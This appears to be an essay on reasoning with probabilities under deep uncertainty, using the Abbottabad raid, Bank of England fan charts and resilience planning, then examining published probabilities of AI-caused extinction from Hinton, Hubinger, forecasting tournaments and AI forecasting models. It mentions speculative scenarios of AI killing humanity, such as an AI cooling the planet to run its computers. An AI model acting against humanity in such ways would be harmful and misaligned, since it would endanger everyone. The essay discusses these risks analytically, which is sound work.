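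Both sides cite the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in support of their view. Estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from 30% upwards. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, cite a report that the leader of the CIA team put it as high as 95%, while most people put it at about 80%. Obama said afterwards that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from his book with King, takes this remark as support for his side. He reads Obama's "50-50" as meaning that the president had to decide without knowing, rather than as a probability of 0.5.

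Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given Obama a single estimate and a separate statement of how far new intelligence might shift it. They reason, as de Finetti did about his unknown urn, that if 40% and 80% seem equally plausible, the probability to act on is 60%, because any other figure would favour one of the two. In KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman complains that by settling on 50–50 Obama implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

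Spiegelhalter calls the idea of agreeing on a single view beforehand "completely wrong", because the person who takes responsibility should also do the weighing. A little algebra supports him. Let *G* be what the United States gains from a raid if bin Laden is there, *L* what it loses if he isn't, and *p* the probability that he is. On average, a raid beats doing nothing if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

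If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the threshold is 20%. Every adviser's estimate is then high enough to justify the raid, so the president can ignore their disagreement. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50%, and his decision depends on which advisers he believes. He could not have seen this from a pooled figure of 60% or from the answer "I don't know".

Kay and Spiegelhalter disagree about whether a probability for a settled fact means anything. Kay says it is meaningless to give a 0.7 probability that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is or it isn't. If he is right, the audience's answer of "half" for the covered coin is also meaningless, and so is every answer in Spiegelhalter's quiz. Spiegelhalter treats the 30% and the 95% as reports of what different advisers believed, and both could be honest. Spiegelhalter has the better argument, because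 a record of numerical answers can show who judges well, while answers of "I don't know" can't be scored.

But the raid doesn't test Kay and King's strongest point, because anyone could list the two possibilities, that bin Laden was in the compound or that he wasn't. The deeper uncertainty was about what might happen once the helicopters took off.

### When the sum has missing terms

The standard theory of rational choice asks you to list your options and everything that might follow from each. You give every outcome *o* a probability and a value *U*, and choose the option *a* with the highest expected value:

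EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Spiegelhalter taught this approach for years, but in a second interview about *The Art of Uncertainty* he dismisses the idea that it describes real decisions, because people don't know all the possible futures, their probabilities or how much they would value them. Elsewhere he is milder, calling it an idealised package that won't work in most circumstances.

An incomplete list of outcomes can make the worse plan look better. Suppose a cheap plan beats a cautious one by 5 points, averaged over every outcome the planners have listed. They have missed an event with a 1% chance, in which the cheap plan would do 1,000 points worse than the cautious one. Including that event takes about 10 points off the cheap plan's average advantage, so the cautious plan is better by about 5. More careful work on the listed outcomes would not reveal this.

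Spiegelhalter first suggests imagining more outcomes. Planners like to write a best case, a worst case and a central one, but he warns that these never cover every possibility and that none will happen as written. The UK Ministry of Defence has gone further and employed science fiction writers, who can add to the list of possible events. In one of their published stories, drones run amok over London, which raises the question of who should govern drone traffic above a crowded city. The ministry also promotes red teams, which look for what could go wrong with a plan and challenge its assumptions, including false ones that everyone shares.

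There is little experimental evidence on whether such exercises prepare anyone for surprises. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested the step of a popular method where planners choose extreme but "plausible" outcomes. They showed 264 people diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths and house prices, and asked for a high and a low figure for a later date. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" or "surprising" ones. The starting house price was £264,244, and the average gap between the high and low figures was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For COVID-19 deaths, "surprising" again produced the widest range, and the ranges for the other two words did not differ significantly.

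The British risk register describes the worst *plausible* version of each disaster, so officials who interpret "plausible" as these volunteers did may stay close to what they already expect. But the volunteers were not experts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a group can spend days on a real exercise. The researchers also measured only how widely the answers ranged. They told everyone which quantity to think about, whereas the problem in 2010 was that emergency planners weren't thinking about ash.

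### Leaving ten per cent over

Any list of possible outcomes will be incomplete. Spiegelhalter admires how the Bank of England handled this in its fan charts, which show forecasts of growth or inflation as shaded bands that widen into the future. The bands cover 30%, 60% and 90% of the Bank's probability. Spiegelhalter labels the remaining 10% "something else", because the Bank did not say how far outside the bands the result might fall. When the pandemic cut British output by about a quarter in the spring of 2020, the result fell in this unmodelled region.

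The chart falls between Kay and King's "I don't know" and a complete probability distribution. It gives a 10% chance that the result will fall outside the widest band but doesn't show how far outside, so nobody can use it to calculate an expected loss. People can test the 10% because the Bank forecasts every quarter. If far more than one result in ten falls outside the widest band, the band is too narrow.

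Spiegelhalter connects this to Cromwell's law, a rule in Bayesian statistics named after Oliver Cromwell, who begged his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. If you give "something else" a probability of zero, no evidence can ever raise it. If you start at 1% and then see evidence that is 1,000 times as probable under "something else" as under your existing theories, the probability of "something else" rises to 91%. But you can't say how probable the evidence is under a theory that nobody has specified, so somebody still has to think of the new explanation. Derbyshire and colleagues make the related point that including a category for "other" in a risk assessment acknowledges that something has been left out but doesn't stop it from surprising you.

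The Bank has since moved away from the charts. A review by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended replacing them with alternative scenarios, and according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts* the Bank accepted all his recommendations. In a footnote, Spiegelhalter regrets the loss of the charts. Taylor recalls in *Central reservations*, a speech about the Bank's forecasting, that it had already replaced the chart with a single illustrative scenario in May 2020. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios instead of one forecast because of the Iran war. Scenarios can explain how a war might affect prices better than a shaded band can, but without probabilities nobody can later check whether the Bank was overconfident.

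### What resilience costs

Spiegelhalter also suggests resilience, which he distinguishes from robustness. A robust plan copes with a long list of events the planners thought of, and a resilient one also copes with events they didn't think of. In the Abbottabad raid, one of the helicopters crashed inside the compound, and the team left with the help of a reserve helicopter, which would have been useful whatever had disabled the first.

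Spares cost money, and Kay recalls that before the financial crisis people regarded this kind of redundancy as inefficiency, and banks returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders. Spiegelhalter recommends physical and mental reserves over systems "optimized solely for current conditions", according to *Sir David Spiegelhalter*, Connect Speakers Bureau's summary of one of his talks. But he still relies on a probability to limit how large those reserves should be. He says that he would not prepare for an alien invasion, because "we got to draw the line somewhere". An invasion would be far worse than a flood, so the only good reason to leave it out is that it is much less likely.

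The probability can be rough. Suppose spare hospital capacity costs £1 billion a year and would save £50 billion in any emergency that fills the wards. The capacity is worth buying if the annual chance of such an emergency is above 2%. Ten independent causes with a 0.3% chance each would together give about 3%, although none of them would justify the expense alone. A planner doesn't need the full list of causes, because past emergencies of every kind are evidence about how often the wards fill up.

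Resilience works only for shocks that strain the same resource. Extra hospital beds don't help when airlines are grounded, and a government choosing between more beds and stronger banks has to compare likelihoods again. Resilience also includes recovery, which is impossible after a disaster that kills everyone. People can only try to prevent such a disaster, and they need some idea of how likely it is to decide how much prevention is worth.

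## What does this imply for stated probabilities of AI catastrophe?

Many people have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, usually as a percentage. In May 2025 the host of a technology podcast asked Spiegelhalter about one such estimate, a 30% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct in the next twenty to thirty years. The host attributed it to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, though Hinton more often says 10% to 20%. Hinton had apparently been asked on an earlier episode how he arrived at 30%, and replied that he knew the probability was more than 1% and less than 100%.

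In TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), Spiegelhalter takes Hinton's figure to mean "a non trivial chance" and agrees that the probability is probably not zero. When the host asks how to measure it, Spiegelhalter says nobody can, because "there's no truth out there". He wouldn't believe a simulation of possible futures either, because its results would depend so heavily on its assumptions. Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, like an intelligence analyst's view of where the war in Ukraine will be in a year. Spiegelhalter would like separate teams to make such judgements and give their reasons.

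Spiegelhalter is still glad that Hinton gave a number. He says he couldn't care less whether someone thinks a thing will happen, and wants their probability instead. He says his own would be "considerably lower", though he grants that Hinton knows more than he does. He then asks what the people who build and regulate AI could do to reduce the probability.

Spiegelhalter doesn't give his own number. "Considerably lower" than 30% could mean 10% or 0.1%, and later in the interview he calls Hinton only "a bit high". He warns against this kind of vagueness in the story of the Bay of Pigs.

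Spiegelhalter has reason to be modest in judging Hinton's views, because he has underestimated him before. When both men were in Cambridge, Hinton kept insisting that neural networks would act intelligently once they were big enough, and Spiegelhalter and his colleagues used to think "poor Geoff". Hinton was right, which is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do. It is a weaker reason to adopt his probability of extinction, which also depends on what companies and governments do.

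### The tournament of 2022

Spiegelhalter mentions that his book discusses surveys of existential risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an unusually elaborate exercise of this kind. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100, and tried to persuade one another in writing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, because they could not wait to see whether forecasts of extinction were right before choosing winners.

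The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter gave 0.25% or less, another quarter gave 12% or more, and few experts or superforecasters changed their minds.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the worried group initially put the probability of AI catastrophe at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups had barely converged after each person had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring them together, but they expected the best one to narrow the gap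 by only about one percentage point.

Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of an AI disaster within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concludes that they disagreed strongly about timing. That is probably right, but the thousand-year question also covered lesser disasters, such as the death of half of humanity, so the longer period may not explain all of the agreement.

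By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. On this question and three tests of AI ability, the experts' probabilities for what happened were between two and four times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which exaggerates the evidence because the results were not independent, since unexpectedly fast progress explains all four.

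Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, finds the same pattern in the following period, with superforecasters underestimating progress by more than AI experts did. Superforecasters who gave a low probability of extinction because they expected slow progress therefore have a reason to raise that probability. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

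In a survey of the public, asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages made people's estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. Answers that depend this much on the wording of the question are hardly judgements, though one of the institute's employees, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities.

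### The figures of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "&gt;10% within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives.

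Hinton told the BBC that a 10% probability of AI catastrophe was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) quotes both remarks in *The problem with P(doom)*. (P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), Hinton also thought it would be silly to say 1%, and now thinks disaster could come within ten years or less. In October he gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

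AI systems now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes the median forecast from four leading AI models. Its main question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The institute had asked a panel of human experts a similar question a few months earlier.

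| Whose figure | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Hinton, to the Guardian | Human extinction | "Coming decades" | 10–20% |
| Median of four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people | End of 2030 | 0.47% |
| Median of four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people | End of 2050 | 6% |
| Median human expert | AI kills over 10% of people | End of 2050 | 2% |

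Harford gives the AI models' figure for 2050 as under 5%. It was 6% at launch but may have changed, since the models repeat their forecasts every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models are probably less independent than Spiegelhalter's separate teams, because they search the same web and may find the same human forecasts.

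The laws of probability allow some comparison even between different events. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger must therefore give more than 10% to that second event. The AI models' median for it is 6%, so he does disagree with them. By contrast, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is consistent with the AI models' 12.3% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date.

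People often lose these details when they repeat a figure. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his forecast as one for 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over a decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of human extinction, but Axios reports that he gave 25% to things going "really, really badly".

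Even a "catastrophe" can be an event in which nobody dies. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But the study counted any financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe.

A figure also depends on assumptions about AI itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Slow progress meant AI that was merely a capable assistant, and rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. For someone who considers only these two cases and gives rapid progress a probability *w*, the overall probability is

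P(catastrophe) = 10% × *w* + 2% × (1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.1, the answer is 2.8%, and if *w* is 0.8, it is 8.4%. Two people with these answers agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be and disagree only about how fast AI will improve. By 2030 they will know who was closer.

### Are they too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. She can also calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.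 Otherwise she can only offer her own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Spiegelhalter would reply that almost every probability involves judgement, including those from a drug trial, but some have more evidence behind them than others. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they call the lack of similar cases "a matter of degree, not kind". Their case is therefore strongest as a complaint about thin evidence. They read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to help its computers run faster.

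Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can find out which forecasters to trust. In their example, two forecasters know the "true" probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the other forecaster needs about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

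That goes too far, because most of the trillion questions are needed only to average out luck on ordinary questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough to tell them apart. A tournament could ask a thousand such questions about storms, bankruptcies and industrial accidents.

But a better objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. You wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if they had an excellent record of predicting elections. Spiegelhalter's account has no answer to this objection. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters, which now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how this success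 declines on less traditional questions.

Harford suggests that AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses might help, because people can observe those losses and perhaps learn from them about larger ones. That depends on whether small and large disasters have similar causes. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, but only a 2% chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity. The second disaster requires about 16 million times as many deaths as the first. If both lay on one Pareto curve, the chance would fall by only about 40% for each tenfold increase in deaths, compared with 80% for the hurricanes in Rasmussen's figures. This comparison is rough, since damage alone can satisfy the first definition. But the experts probably expect the worst disasters to happen differently from software errors and cyberattacks,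 in which case a record of small accidents would be a poor guide to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high P(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Both are plausible sources of bias, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring rules is less convincing. Some rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens, which they think makes it rational to report the higher end of one's range. But if a forecaster is torn equally between 1% and 1 in 10,000, her best answer is the average, about 0.5%, under both the Brier score and the harsher rules. Although this is much closer to the higher figure, it is the probability she actually holds, so the scoring rule has not biased her estimate.

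Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages people who benefit from them, and it owes those people an explanation, which a forecaster's 10% doesn't provide. Spiegelhalter could accept this, because he asks for the reasons along with the number. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments must prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. That relies on a judgement of probability, as does Spiegelhalter's refusal to prepare for an alien invasion.

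Karger similarly says in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already assume the risks are big enough to matter, and that published forecasts let people say how far they disagree and why. He admits that nobody knows how to get reliable answers about very small probabilities, and that policymakers find an analyst's explanation easier to use than a "black box number".

### What are the numbers for?

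Harford points out that people make forecasts for many reasons, including to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. He doubts that swapping P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI.

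Hinton has more or less answered Spiegelhalter. According to 字母榜, he says he isn't predicting anything and only wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He adds that you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

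Hinton openly uses the number to get attention. This fits Spiegelhalter's reading of it as "a non trivial chance". But people get into cars every day knowing that they might crash, so the car comparison works only if the chance really is somewhere near 10%, and that claim again needs evidence.

Hinton was replying to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang himself put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. On Spiegelhalter's view, this is as much a personal judgement as Hinton's 10%. Taken literally, it also breaks Cromwell's law, since no evidence could change a probability of zero. If Huang only meant "very small", the AI models' estimates for 2030 are broadly in line with his.

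A probability can also help people decide where to put their effort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discusses Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who has given up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average.

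This calculation uses only the change in the probability, but the starting figure affects how believable that change is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk but more than a quarter of a 0.38% risk. Someone also has to guess how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, which may be even harder to judge than the risk itself.

Spiegelhalter uses the number to ask what controls could reduce it. As with the Abbottabad raid, people often don't need to agree on the probability to agree on what to do. If a safety measure is justified whenever the risk is above 0.1%, the median superforecaster of 2022 and Hubinger should both support it. If it is justified only above 1%, they have to argue about the probability, and the reasons for their estimates become more useful than the estimates themselves.

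### Giving a number to something deeply uncertain

According to a summary in the online magazine Huxley, *The Art of Uncertainty* uses the state of AI in 25 years as an example of deep uncertainty, where people can't assign probabilities. Yet Spiegelhalter welcomed Hinton's probability for an outcome of AI over a similar period.

One way to reconcile these views is to separate the event from the ways it could happen. Nobody can list every possible answer to "What will AI be like in 2050?", but the answer to "Will AI have killed everyone by 2050?" is either yes or no. You can give each of those answers a rough probability without listing all the ways AI might kill everyone, just as a hospital planner can estimate the chance of full wards without listing everything that might fill them.

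This makes Spiegelhalter's position consistent, but it doesn't make the number well founded. The planner has a record of past emergencies, whereas a forecaster of extinction has to make allowance for routes that nobody has thought of. Suppose her model of the known routes gives a risk of 1 in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 5%. Her overall probability is

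0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of it comes from the 1% and the 5%, and her model cannot supply either. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point against forecasters who allow for unknown unknowns, and they are right that such forecasts must be guesses. But leaving out the second term would give 1 in a million, which is about 500 times lower than what she believes.

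On a simpler reading, Spiegelhalter may have welcomed the 30% mainly because it showed that Hinton considered extinction a real possibility without claiming to know that it would happen. In that case, he was not relying on the precise figure.

### What a stated figure should include

Spiegelhalter's principles suggest that anyone who states a probability of AI catastrophe should also supply the following. The list is inferred from his work; he does not give it himself.

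- Whose judgement it is. A median of several people also needs the range, since it can hide the kind of disagreement that Obama heard from his advisers.
- Which event it refers to, defined well enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. "Doom" and "really, really badly" are too vague.
- A date. "The coming decades" could mean 2045 or 2090.
- The main assumptions, such as how fast AI improves and whether governments restrict it.
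- How much confidence the forecaster has in the analysis, and what evidence would change the number.

Hubinger's post meets the first three requirements. The institute's expert panel also meets the fourth, and its result could be written as "In May and June 2026 the median member of a panel of AI experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by the end of 2050. The median was 1% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 5% if it was rapid." The confidence rating should be low, given the available evidence.
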